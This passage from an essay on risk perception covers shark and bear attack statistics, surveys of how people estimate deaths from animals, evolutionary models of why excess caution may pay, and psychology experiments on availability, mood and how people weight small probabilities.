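Records of shark attacks are much better. The Florida Museum of Natural History's International Shark Attack File (ISAF) investigates each reported case. *The ISAF 2025 shark attack report* lists 65 confirmed unprovoked bites for 2025, nine of them fatal. It also lists 29 provoked bites, which include bites on people who were feeding sharks or spearfishing, and 12 deaths in total. The number of bites is a poor guide to where sharks kill people. The United States had the most unprovoked bites, with 25, but only one was fatal, while Australia had 21 bites and five deaths. Florida had 11 of the US bites and no deaths.

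The number of deaths varies a lot from year to year. The Florida Museum of Natural History's *Unprovoked shark bites plummeted in 2024* (2025) reports four deaths in 2024, and the University of Florida's *Global shark bites return to average in 2025* (2026) gives a ten-year average of six. If deaths happened independently at a steady average of six a year, about 29% of years would have four or fewer and 15% would have nine or more. Headlines could therefore report a lull in 2024 and a surge in 2025 even if the danger had not changed.

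White sharks killed three surfers in Australia in 2025, an average risk of 0.11 micromorts for each of the country's roughly 28 million residents. A rate per hour is more useful to a surfer, but calculating it requires an estimate of time spent in the water. If half a million Australians each surfed for 100 hours a year, or 50 million hours in total, the risk would be 0.06 micromorts an hour. Each surfer's yearly risk would be six micromorts, slightly more than the risk of one skydive.

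Fox's figure of 170 micromorts a year for a driver comes to nearly 0.5 an hour for someone who spends an hour a day in the car. An hour of driving would then be about eight times as likely to kill someone as a shark is during an hour of surfing. The number of surfing hours is a guess, but the driving risk would still be higher than the shark risk if the half a million surfers averaged anything over 13 hours a year in the water. Sharks also killed more people than usual in 2025, so the shark risk in a typical year would be lower.

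Swimmers have more reason to worry about drowning than about sharks. KFI AM 640's *California's Deadly Distinction in U.S. Shark Attack Statistics* (2026) cites a government figure of more than 4,000 drownings a year in the United States. Many of these happen in pools and rivers, where there are no sharks, so the sea is less than 4,000 times as likely to drown a swimmer as a shark is to kill one, though the ratio is probably still large.

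### What people believe

The 1978 survey of causes of death had two entries for animals. "Venomous bite or sting", which covered snakes, bees and wasps, had a true rate of 23.5 deaths per 100 million people a year. "Nonvenomous animal", which covered animals such as dogs and bears, had a true rate of 63. The estimates again come from two groups, one given the number of car deaths as a reference and the other the number of electrocutions.

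| Cause | Recorded deaths per year | Estimate by people told "50,000" | Estimate by people told "1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venomous bite or sting | 48 | 535 | 233 |
| Nonvenomous animal | 129 | 298 | 102 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues asked two groups of people to estimate deaths from various causes. One group overestimated deaths from venomous animals by a factor of five and the other by a factor of eleven. For nonvenomous animals, one group guessed about twice the true number and the other guessed slightly too low. Estimates for equally rare causes also tended to be too high. Compared with those, the estimates for venomous animals were 67% or 85% higher, depending on the group, and the estimates for nonvenomous animals were 29% or 46% lower. When asked whether nonvenomous animals or tornadoes killed more people, only about one participant in five chose animals, which killed about 40%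 more.

The survey doesn't prove that people exaggerate predator attacks. Its entry for nonvenomous animals included bears, and people underestimated that risk. Newspaper coverage doesn't explain the contrast with the entry for venomous animals. In six months of issues, the local paper reported four deaths from nonvenomous animals and none from venomous ones. Participants may well have been thinking of dogs when they answered about nonvenomous animals and snakes when they answered about venomous ones. The survey had no separate entries for sharks, wolves or cougars, so it can't show whether people would have overestimated the risk from them.

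People can fear wolves without overestimating the risk of an attack. Many people who live near wolves say they are afraid of them, according to Linnell's 2002 review, but they may also know that wolves haven't killed anyone in their country for decades. To show that their fear is excessive, we would need to know what it makes them do. Keeping a child close in wolf country is a small inconvenience compared with giving up walks in the forest for life.

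People who live with dangerous animals aren't always very frightened of them. *Snakebite Envenomation, Attitudes, and Behavior toward Snakes in Banten, Indonesia* describes interviews with 127 people. Of these, 41% had met a venomous snake near home in the past year, but only 13% said that venomous snakes had been a problem. The Agta once left a dead python on the path to Headland's outhouse and hid in the bushes to watch. They laughed when he shouted for help. They knew far better than he did what a live python could do, so ignorance of the danger can't explain their laughter.

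### Whether fear of snakes is inborn

Some researchers think humans inherit a fear of snakes because snakes killed their ancestors. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* argues that this danger led primates to evolve better eyesight and a special ability to notice snakes before consciously attending to them. According to the paper, the attacks left no fossil record, so the evidence is indirect, such as the Agta interviews and a count of 142 encounters between snakes and one group of chimpanzees in Senegal over four years. Greene found records of snakes attacking 26 other species of primate.

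This shows that snakes have long been dangerous to primates, which an inherited fear would require, but it doesn't show that the fear exists. Headland was more confident in SMU's news item *Study*, saying the data "support the theory that we have a genetic phobia" of snakes. Yong reports that this claim isn't in the research itself, and points out that young babies don't show fear of snakes, though they may pick out pictures of them faster than other objects. He also doubts the argument about eyesight, because how well a primate perceives depth is unrelated to how long its ancestors lived alongside snakes.

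A third possibility is that primates inherit a readiness to learn to fear snakes. In the 1980s, the psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook worked with rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and weren't afraid of snakes. The monkeys became afraid after watching videos of other monkeys reacting to snakes with alarm. The researchers also edited the videos so that the same alarm seemed to be about flowers, but monkeys that watched these didn't become afraid of flowers. This fits the evidence from babies better than a fully inborn fear does, since a baby could notice snakes quickly and still have to learn from others to fear them. Learning the fear from parents or films would also help explain how someone in a city can be terrified of snakes without ever having met one.

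### Shark nets, culls and bear hunts

New South Wales has hung shark nets off its busiest beaches since 1937. Sharks can swim around or under the nets, so any protection comes mainly from catching some of the sharks that pass. The nets also kill turtles, dolphins and harmless sharks. Deaths at netted beaches have been very rare, but shark deaths were rare to begin with, and lifeguards and emergency medicine improved greatly over the same decades. The low number of deaths therefore doesn't prove that the nets work, though their supporters take it as proof.

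It is hard to tell whether any such programme works, because deaths are so rare. Suppose that a state averages one shark death a year and a programme halves the risk. Over the next ten years, we would expect five deaths instead of ten. But if the programme did nothing, there would still be about a 7% chance of five or fewer deaths in that time, so even after a decade the government couldn't be confident that it had saved anyone.

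Western Australia had several fatal shark attacks close together, so some response was reasonable. In early 2014, the state set baited hooks off popular beaches. The hooks caught 172 sharks in about three months, but these were mostly the wrong animals, and none was a great white, the species people blamed for most of the deaths. The state's environmental regulator advised against continuing, and the government gave up its plan to repeat the programme in later summers.

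In 2025, New South Wales planned to remove the shark nets from a few beaches as a trial, but put the plan on hold after a shark killed a surfer in Sydney that September. One more death hardly changes the best estimate of the risk, and it gives no information about whether nets reduce it. The trial might have provided some, although a few beaches would probably have had too few attacks to settle the question. The delay is easy to understand politically, because a minister who removes a net will get the blame for the next death near that beach, regardless of the statistics.

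Alarm about bears was more justified in Japan, where they killed 13 people in 2025, more than twice the previous annual record, and injured more than 200. Averaged over the country, the risk of death was about a tenth of a micromort per resident. Most of the deaths were in Iwate and Akita, two northern prefectures with a combined population of about two million, where the risk was several micromorts per resident. Some attacks happened in towns, where residents had never expected to need precautions against bears.

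The government aimed its response at the places where the danger had risen. From September 2025, a revised law let local authorities approve emergency shooting of bears in residential areas, which the old rules had made very difficult. In November, soldiers went to Akita to help transport traps, though they had no orders to shoot. We will need several years of data to tell how much these measures help. Bears come into towns more often when the autumn crop of acorns and beechnuts fails, as it did in 2025, so attacks would probably fall after a good crop even if the government had done nothing. A fair test would compare years with similar crops, or towns that removed bears with similar towns that did not.

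## Evolutionary models of when excess caution pays

Predators killed enough people in some foraging societies for a little extra caution to have been useful, even if they were seldom a main cause of death. Biologists have used mathematical models to work out how much caution evolution should favour. In some, an animal does best by fleeing noises that are almost always harmless, though an animal or person this cautious doesn't necessarily overestimate the danger. In other models, evolution favours boldness.

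### The smoke detector principle

Smoke alarms often go off when somebody burns toast. People put up with these false alarms because an alarm that failed to go off during a fire would be far worse. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of disease, applied the same reasoning to the body's defences, such as fear, pain and vomiting, and called it the smoke detector principle.

Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, considers an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. The noise is too loud for a mouse, but it may not be a lion. Running away costs the impala C whether or not there is a lion, and staying costs it H if there is one. If running always works, it pays when

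p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

where p is the chance that the noise came from a lion.

If running uses 100 units of energy and being caught is equivalent to losing 100,000, the impala should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 0.1%. If it hears 1,000 noises that each carry exactly this chance, running from all of them would use 100,000 units. Ignoring them all would lose the same amount on average, because one of the noises would come from a lion. The impala is therefore no worse off for running, even though 999 out of 1,000 flights are false alarms. Nesse recalls that he couldn't at first believe his own calculations.

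Running doesn't always work. Nesse allows for this in *What's Your Law?* (2004) by comparing the expected harm with and without the defence. If running only halves the harm, it is worthwhile for the impala only when the chance of a lion is above 0.2%, twice the threshold that applies when running always works.

The figure of 999 in 1,000 applies only to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower. That share depends on how common real danger is and how well the animal can recognise it. Nesse calculated it for cases in which an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as fleeing. When half of all suspicious noises come from real danger, the animal runs from practically everything, so half of its flights are false alarms. When only a tenth come from real danger, 89% of flights are false alarms. In his example,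 sharper senses reduce this to 65% without making the animal miss many more predators.

Real animals do raise many false alarms. According to WordDisk's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*, more than half of the alarm responses in flocks of greylag geese happen with no predator nearby, as do over three quarters of those in willow tits and semipalmated sandpipers. These rates fit the principle but hardly test it, because birds that had poor information or copied a nervous neighbour would also raise many false alarms, even if their thresholds were badly set. A proper test would require knowing how much each kind of error harms the animal and how much the cues of real and imagined danger overlap. Nesse looked for data on the overlap and found none.

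The same calculation can weigh against a precaution. Nesse points out that many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. The loss of parking is small each day but adds up over decades. He suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

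### Caution without false beliefs

Psychologists have extended this reasoning from the body's defences to human judgment in what they call error management theory. Johnson et al. (2013) argue that the theory should apply widely, since people rarely know the exact probability of an outcome and the two possible errors are seldom equally harmful. According to some stronger versions of the theory, evolution gave people mistaken beliefs because the mistakes were useful.

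McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that this conflates biased behaviour with biased belief. Someone can make one kind of error much more often than the other without having biased beliefs. In their example, George Clooney is in a singles bar and thinks it worth approaching any woman who has more than a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach everyone and be rejected 98% of the time, even though he judges his chances correctly. Similarly, the impala can run from a noise while correctly judging that there is almost certainly no lion.

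A false belief could even make matters worse. If the impala thought lions were ten times as likely as they are, and still ran when it judged the chance to be 0.1%, it would run when the true chance was only 0.01%. Each of those flights would use up 100 units to avoid an expected loss of 10.

McKay and Efferson accept that mistaken beliefs can help when something prevents accurate ones, for example if the brain tissue needed to form them would use too much energy. Someone judging when an approaching object will arrive does best to estimate the time correctly and get ready early. But if the person can't avoid errors, it is better to expect the object too soon than too late. Supporters of the theory therefore need to explain why evolution couldn't produce accurate estimates, and McKay and Efferson think they had largely neglected this.

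Beliefs are also hard to infer from behaviour. A swimmer who stays out of the sea for fear of sharks may correctly estimate how often attacks happen, but think that swimming when a shark is near is a far worse mistake than staying out when none is.

### Should prey overestimate predators?

Biologists have also debated whether animals should overestimate danger. In 1992 Amos Bouskila and Daniel Blumstein modelled an animal that had to choose 25 times between two feeding places. In one, it was almost perfectly safe but had only a 15% chance of finding food each time. In the other, it had an 80% chance of finding food, which was also twice as rich, but a 4% chance of being killed. The animal also died if its energy reserves fell too low. They asked how much misjudging the 4% risk would harm the animal.

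In Bouskila and Blumstein's model, an animal that misjudged the risk of predation lost very little fitness (expected reproductive success), especially if it overestimated the risk. Koops and Abrahams reran the model in *Life history and the fitness consequences of imperfect information* and found that the animal could believe the risk was anywhere from 2.4% to 9.8% and lose less than 0.1% of its fitness. Bouskila and Blumstein concluded that when accurate information is hard to get, animals should use simple rules that overestimate the risk. Blumstein (2008) later drew the same lesson for human security. The model shows that large overestimates can do little harm, but an animal with perfect information that took no effort to get would still do best.

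Abrams (1994), in *Should Prey Overestimate the Risk of Predation*, replied that the bias could go either way. If underestimating harms an animal less than overestimating does, it should behave as though the risk were lower than it is. For an animal balancing the risk of predation against the risk of starvation, he found that the direction usually depends on the third derivative of the curve relating starvation to predation risk, as long as the animal isn't too uncertain. The animal should underestimate predation risk if that derivative is positive and overestimate it if negative.

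The third derivative measures how quickly the bend in a curve changes, and a simple case shows why it matters. Let an animal feed in the open for x hours, with a chance m of being killed in each hour and a chance e^(−x) of starving. Its total risk of death is roughly

m × x + e^(−x)

which is lowest when e^(−x) = m. Now suppose the animal believes that the hourly risk is k times its true value. It will feed for the wrong length of time, and its extra risk of death will be

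m × (k − 1 − ln k)

Overestimating the hourly risk by 50% adds about 0.09m, while underestimating it by 50% adds 0.19m. This agrees with Abrams's condition, because the third derivative of e^(−x) is negative. But estimating the risk at double its true value adds 0.31m, more than the 0.19m from estimating it at half. Which mistake is less harmful therefore depends partly on whether animals tend to be wrong by equal amounts or by equal factors.

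Bouskila and colleagues answered in *Prey under stochastic conditions should probably overestimate predation risk* (1995), and Abrams (1995), in *Overestimation Versus Underestimation of Predation Risk*, responded in the same issue of the *American Naturalist*. Neither side persuaded Koops and Abrahams that a general rule exists. They traced the difference to assumptions about what extra food is worth. In the 1992 model, an animal that avoided starvation got full marks however thin it was, so it lost nothing by being too cautious until it was nearly starving. This might suit a bird trying to survive the winter. It doesn't suit a male guppy, which can use spare energy to court females. When Koops and Abrahams changed this assumption and kept the true risk at 4%, they got these results:

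| How food affects reproductive success | Beliefs about the 4% risk that cost almost nothing |
|---|---|
| Only survival matters | 2.4% to 9.8% |
| Success rises steadily with food | 1.6% to 5.4% |
| The first extra food helps most | 3.2% to 4.4% |
| Success rises slowly, then fast, then levels off | 3.2% to 6.8% |

In the second and third cases, an underestimate harms the animal less than an overestimate of the same size. Even a change in the point at which more food stops helping can reverse which error is more harmful. So to claim that people evolved to exaggerate danger, a biologist needs to show that caution did our ancestors little harm. It may have done great harm to people who had to hunt and gather every day.

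### When predators are common

Nesse's rule treats each decision separately and implies that an animal should be jumpier where predators are more common. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) found in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that the opposite can be true when an animal makes the same decision repeatedly.

In their main model, an animal uses one unit of energy each period. If it feeds, it gains two units, but it dies if a predator is present. If it flees, it is safe but gains nothing. It starves when its reserves reach zero and reproduces once it has ten units. The researchers calculated how strong a sign of danger should be before the animal flees. This threshold rose as they increased the chance of a predator from 5% to 10% and then 20% per period, so the best policy was bolder when predators were more common.

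An animal that flees has to make up the lost food later, among the same predators. With a 10% chance of a predator in each period, an animal with five units of food has about a 90% chance of eventually reproducing if it feeds and gets up to six, and about 86% if it flees and drops to four. It should flee when the chance of a predator right now is more than about 5%, because staying then reduces its chance of reproducing more than fleeing does. If predators become more common, staying is more dangerous, but so is every later meal the animal needs to make up for fleeing. It also gets hungrier each time it flees, until it has to feed despite fairly clear signs of danger.

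This reversal has limits. Trimmer and colleagues added a constant risk of death from an unavoidable cause, such as disease. Caution then rose as predators went from rare to fairly common, and fell again when they were very common. The reversal also doesn't apply if predators will soon leave, because the animal can hide and eat later, so it should be more careful when danger is high.

There is some experimental evidence for this. Cichlid fish that had lived with a high background risk reacted less strongly to chemical alarm cues than fish from a safer background, although results across species are mixed. Trimmer and colleagues warn that an animal's visible fear may therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous it thinks its surroundings are. The same might be true of people. A herder who must enter bear country every day can't turn back at every possible sign of a bear, whereas a holidaymaker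 loses only a walk by doing so. The holidaymaker could look more frightened even if both gave the same estimate of the danger.

### Dangers that kill many relatives at once

The models so far consider one animal's chance of dying. They don't explain why someone would fear a danger that kills many people together more than one that kills the same number separately. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (McNamara, Dall and Houston, 2025) offers an explanation based on how mass deaths affect genes.

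In one model, a gene affects how its carriers deal with risk. Some carriers die independently of one another, for instance through bad luck in finding food. Others die from aggregate risks, which are catastrophes such as storms that strike at an average rate λ and kill a proportion p of all carriers each time. Natural selection favours the gene that multiplies fastest over the long run. Because populations grow by multiplication, this depends on the average change in the logarithm of the number of carriers.

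The logarithm matters because deaths concentrated in one year leave fewer survivors to reproduce than the same yearly death rates spread over several years. If 10% of the carriers die in each of six years and nobody is born, 53% remain (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If 60% die in one year and none in the other five, only 40% remain, even though the yearly death rates add up to 60% in both cases.

Let R be the birth rate and D the rate of independent deaths. Between catastrophes, the logarithm of the number of carriers grows at R − D. Each catastrophe multiplies their number by 1 − p, which adds ln(1 − p), a negative number, to the logarithm. The long-run growth rate is therefore

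r = R − D + λ × ln(1 − p)

A carrier's average yearly risk of dying in a catastrophe is λ × p. To compare this with the risk of an independent death, we can rewrite the formula as

r = R − (D + α × λ × p), where α = −ln(1 − p) ÷ p

A shared death slows the gene's spread α times as much as an independent one. If a catastrophe kills 60% of the carriers, α is about 1.5. If such a catastrophe strikes every 20 years, it causes an average death rate of 3% a year but slows the gene's spread as much as independent deaths at 4.6% a year would. If it kills one carrier in a thousand, α is 1.0005, so a shared death counts almost exactly the same as an independent one. α reaches 10 only if the catastrophe kills all but about one in 22,000 carriers.

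McNamara and colleagues apply this to a choice between driving and flying, prompted by the Americans who drove instead of flying after September 2001. In their model, a driver dies on a journey with probability μ, independently of other drivers. Everyone who flies that day shares one plane, which crashes with probability λ and kills them all. The gene sets the proportion p of journeys that its carriers make by plane. Its growth rate is highest when μ = λ ÷ (1 − p), which gives

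p = 1 − λ ÷ μ

If flying is twice as safe as driving, half the carriers should drive, so that one crash can't kill them all. But if flying is 100 times safer, 99% should fly. Driving and flying then cause nearly equal numbers of deaths, because the few drivers face a much higher risk. The average carrier is about twice as likely to die as if everyone had flown, but about 50 times less likely than if everyone had driven. So the model can justify having a few carriers drive, but not a general refusal to fly when flying is that much safer.

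An airliner full of strangers holds a tiny fraction of the people who carry any particular gene, so α is practically 1. McNamara and colleagues agree that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense unless someone is travelling with a large proportion of their close relatives. They suggest that people inherited feelings that suited a time when a disaster could kill most of a person's kin. This explanation requires either that early humans seldom moved between groups or that storms and droughts hit many groups together. Present-day hunter-gatherers move between groups quite often, which counts against the first possibility but not the second.

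The model also does little to explain the fear of sharks or wolves. Predators usually kill one person at a time, so a gene that made people dread shared disasters would not make them more afraid of wolves.

### Sudden losses and social circles

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argued that people shouldn't be considered irrational for fearing a sudden disaster more than a continuing danger that kills as many people. They simulated populations in which the same number of people died either all at once or over ten years, and counted the years of life lost, including those of children who were never born. The populations usually lost more years to the sudden disaster, especially when it killed children or young adults.

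Much of this result seems to come from when the deaths happen. In the paper's simplest example, a population of 40 loses five young adults, either all in the first period or one in each of the first five periods. By the paper's count, the sudden loss removes 20 more person-years than the gradual one. But the sudden deaths also come earlier on average. If we rerun the example with the sudden loss in the third period, halfway through the gradual one, the difference disappears. Someone who doesn't know when a disaster will strike has no reason to assume it will come at the start.

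McNamara and colleagues object to Bodemer and colleagues' analysis for other reasons. It counts people rather than copies of a gene, its answer depends on how many years it covers, and it leaves out how often disasters happen. Bodemer and colleagues did say that any evolutionary origin for the fear was speculation.

In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) measured fear directly. They reasoned that an early human who lost everyone they knew would have been unlikely to survive, so people should be most afraid of events that could kill about as many people as they regularly deal with, estimated at roughly 100. Deaths beyond that number should add little fear, because the person's whole circle would already be gone.

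They tested the idea in nine experiments in several countries. In the first four, people read that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated their fear from 0 to 10. Fear was higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but about the same for 1,000 as for 100. Some of these experiments were too small to establish much. The factory experiment had only 30 participants, and its results were so uncertain that fear could have risen or fallen by two points between 100 and 1,000 deaths. The seventh experiment, with 138 Spanish students, is more convincing. Fear rose by 1.2 points from 10 to 100 deaths and fell by 0.3 from 100 to 1,000, with a standard error of about 0.3 for each change.

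The experiments also ruled out the explanation that 100 and 1,000 feel like similar numbers. People rated 1,000 as clearly larger than 100 when the numbers stood alone, and expected to be more upset about losing 1,000 euros than 100. In the last experiment, German students showed the usual pattern for deaths in Germany, but when the disease was in Egypt, their fear didn't depend on the number of deaths.

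The link with social circles is weaker. In two experiments, Americans said how many deaths it would take to make them as afraid as possible, and the median answer was 100 both times. In one experiment, the median reported social circle was 77 people, but people with larger circles didn't reliably name larger numbers of deaths (the correlation was only 0.11). Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people may rely on a general idea of how large a social circle is. They also mention that 100 may just be the largest group that comes to mind easily.

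Their results don't fit easily with the idea that fear follows a person's own danger. In a town of 100,000, a disease that kills 100 people gives each resident a 0.1% chance of dying, and one that kills 1,000 gives them 1%. This tenfold rise in risk made no detectable difference to how afraid people were, which looks more like what Sunstein calls probability neglect than a finely adjusted response. It also doesn't fit the aggregate-risk model very well, since in a large town 1,000 deaths would threaten a greater share of someone's relatives than 100 would.

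### Testing whether modern fears are leftovers

All these models are compatible with the mismatch hypothesis, the idea that a response that helped people in the past can work badly in surroundings they haven't had time to evolve for. Nesse applies it to people in cities who are terrified of snakes. He argues that in the countryside they would learn to tell dangerous snakes from harmless ones, but in a city they have no chance to. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, describes panic attacks as emergency responses that occur when there is no danger. A person who has one may react as though they had met a real predator, become more easily alarmed and stop leaving the house, which modern life makes possible.

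This is plausible for snakes, but it is easy to invent a similar story for almost any fear. Someone could explain the fear of nuclear reactors by saying that they resemble an old danger, such as poison. To be testable, the hypothesis has to specify in advance which fears should be strong. For example, since other people killed far more of the Hiwi and the Ache than animals did, one might expect humans to learn to fear hostile strangers more quickly than they learn to fear large carnivores.

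The main alternative to the mismatch hypothesis is that people learn how cautious to be. Nathan Fox (2024) suggests that they may inherit an ability to adjust their caution to the consequences of mistakes, which they learn from experience and from other people. Researchers could test this with a game in which players respond to uncertain warnings. Missing a real threat would at first be penalized more than a false alarm, and later less. If players soon became bolder, and did so as quickly for pictures of snakes as for pictures of faulty wiring, there would be little need to explain their caution by ancient dangers. If they stayed cautious only about snakes, even after the same number of bad experiences with both, that would support the mismatch hypothesis. To find out whether players also had false beliefs, researchers could pay them for accurate estimates and penalize overestimates and underestimates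 equally, as McKay and Efferson's argument requires.

A separate experiment could test the aggregate-risk model by keeping each person's chance of death the same and changing who shares the danger. Participants could choose between a journey on which their relatives would live or die independently and one on which a single accident could kill 60% of them at once. If the model is right, participants should prefer the independent journey when the individual risk is equal, and should still accept it at up to about one and a half times the risk. The preference should disappear with strangers, unless people extend to them a feeling that evolved for relatives. If participants would accept ten times the risk to avoid the shared accident, the model would explain only a small part of their dread.

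## Experiments on imagination, emotion and small probabilities

Psychologists have used experiments to study what happens in someone's mind between hearing about a shark attack and staying out of the sea. Evolutionary arguments may suggest why people are cautious, but they don't show these mental steps. In the experiments, psychologists change what people recall, how they feel or how they learn the odds, and then measure their judgments and choices. Some of the most famous results have held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, and others have not.

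### What comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman tested the availability heuristic by playing people recordings of 39 names. In some recordings, 19 of the names belonged to very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 to less famous men. In the others, the men were the more famous ones. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Another 86 people tried to write down the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

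This is better evidence than the same paper's experiment on K and four other consonants. Most consonants are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, but those five are exceptions, so a person who applied the general rule would have got the answer wrong without searching their memory for words. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked German speakers about a wider range of letters and found no general bias toward the first position.

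People must also judge things they can only imagine. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 Israeli school students how many different committees of a given size they could form from ten people. There are as many committees of two as of eight, because each choice of two leaves out a different eight. But the students' estimates fell as the committees got larger, presumably because several separate pairs are easier to picture than many distinct groups of eight.

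An accident that has never happened may similarly seem more likely if it is easy to picture. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, warned that merely discussing an unlikely hazard could make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example was scientists working on recombinant DNA, who told the public about remote risks from newly created organisms and soon regretted it.

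Imagination can also make people complacent. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and divided 100 failures among them. With the full diagram, they put about 8 failures under "all other problems". Some students saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Their number for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 to cover the missing branches, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. Availability may therefore lead people to exaggerate the risk of an accident they can picture and overlook one that nobody has mentioned.

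### Ease of recall or number of examples

The famous names may have seemed more numerous because they came to mind easily, or because people recalled more of them. To separate these explanations, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (*Ease of Retrieval as Information*, 1990) asked 40 German students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive or unassertive. Students found it difficult to think of 12. Those who listed 12 assertive acts had more evidence of their assertiveness, but they rated themselves less assertive (5.2 out of 10) than those who listed 6 (6.3). Students who listed 12 unassertive acts rated themselves more assertive than those who listed 6. The researchers concluded that students had treated the difficulty of recall as a sign that such acts were rare.

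The first result was only marginally significant, but a second experiment with 158 students gave a similar, somewhat clearer result. In a third experiment, described by Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), students could blame the difficulty of recalling examples on distracting music. They then based their ratings on the number of examples and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling 12.

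Larger replications of the assertiveness experiment have found no evidence of an effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) tested 661 people in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, and an earlier attempt used a national sample of 1,323 Americans. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), who combined 263 studies of ease of recall and found a medium-sized effect. That effect shrank by up to a third when they allowed for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish successful experiments and leave out failures).

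One explanation, from Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), is that the combined estimate gave small studies as much weight as large ones, so seven results with fewer than ten participants each strongly influenced it. Weighting the studies by size reduced the corrected effect to almost zero. In a newer collection of published tests, 83% were statistically significant, although studies with such low statistical power should have produced significant results only about 8% of the time.

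The large replications deserve more trust than the many small successes. But they weaken the claim about ease much more than availability as a whole, because the number of names people remembered could explain the famous-names result. They also concern how people see their own personality, and most adults have settled views on that. People might be easier to influence on a question where they have no settled view, such as how many people die of botulism.

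### Mood, risk and benefit

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read a newspaper-style account of a death, then estimate how often various causes kill people. Reading the account raised estimates for all the causes, whether or not they resembled the one in the story. Reading about a fatal fire did not raise estimates for fires more than for leukaemia, as it should have if the account worked by bringing similar cases to mind. A sad story that mentioned no death or danger raised estimates almost as much, and a cheerful story lowered them.

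This needn't conflict with Pachur's finding that drama hardly affects how people rank causes of death, since a mood that raises every estimate alike leaves the ranking unchanged. But not all unpleasant moods raise estimates of risk. In 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that angry people judged risks more optimistically than fearful people did.

Feelings about a technology may also shape what people believe about it. People who think a technology is risky usually think it has few benefits, although many risky things are very useful. Finucane (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, proposed that people judge both risks and benefits from an overall feeling of liking or disliking, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. In one experiment, Finucane's group found that the link between the two judgments became stronger when people had to answer quickly.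 In another, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People's ratings of the other quality also changed, as the affect heuristic predicts.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). Learning that a technology was very risky made people think it less beneficial, and learning that it was safe made them think it more beneficial. Learning that it was very beneficial made it seem safer, but, contrary to the theory, learning that it had few benefits didn't make it seem riskier.

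The replication didn't test whether emotion caused these changes, as Efendic and colleagues acknowledge. A reader could reach the same conclusions by reasoning. For example, someone who learns that a kind of power station often breaks down might sensibly expect it to supply less electricity and cause more accidents. To show that feelings are responsible, researchers would have to change people's feelings without giving them information that could support the same conclusions.

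Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to do this while also varying availability. He asked 143 Americans to think of either two or eight people in their social circle who had died from each of 11 causes, including homicide, skin cancer and heart attacks. Some causes appeared with an unpleasant photograph. Participants then estimated how many people die from each cause a year and said how much public money they would spend to save one person.

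Asking people to think of eight deaths instead of two raised the median estimate from 25,000 to 30,000 deaths a year and the median spending from $40,000 to $50,000. The ease-of-recall theory predicts the opposite, since thinking of eight deaths is harder than thinking of two and should have made the cause seem rarer. The photographs had no detectable effect on the estimates or the spending.

The experiment was a poor way to compare the effects of memory and emotion, though, because the photographs barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average rating was 17.4 with a photograph and 18.5 without one. People already felt bad about breast cancer and car crashes. They may also have taken the request for eight deaths as a hint that the cause was common, especially as they couldn't think of a single case in 63% of the trials. But Efendić found no significant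 effect when he looked only at those trials, where a hint should have worked just as well.

### How much weight a small chance gets

The experiments so far mostly concern judged frequency and felt risk. Prospect theory concerns choices in which people already know the odds. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated decision weights from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles. For losses, their formula for the weight of a probability p was

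w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For a 1% chance of losing $10,000, the top of the fraction is about 0.042 and the bottom about 1.05, so the weight is 0.04, four times the actual probability. If we assume for simplicity that people mind losses in proportion to their size, they act as if the expected loss were $400 instead of $100. A 99% chance has a weight of about 0.945, slightly less than the actual probability.

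The formula also implies that people value certainty. Cutting a risk from 1% to zero lowers the weight people give it by 0.04, while cutting it from 51% to 50% lowers that weight by 0.006. Someone might therefore pay six times as much for the first reduction, although both reduce the expected loss by the same amount.

This part of the theory has replicated well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 questions to about 4,100 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94% of the effects. But most risks that frighten people are far smaller than 1%, the lowest probability in the 1992 gambles. For a one-in-a-million risk, the formula gives a weight about 70 times the probability, but this is a guess well beyond the data. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

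### Electric shocks, cancer and terrorism

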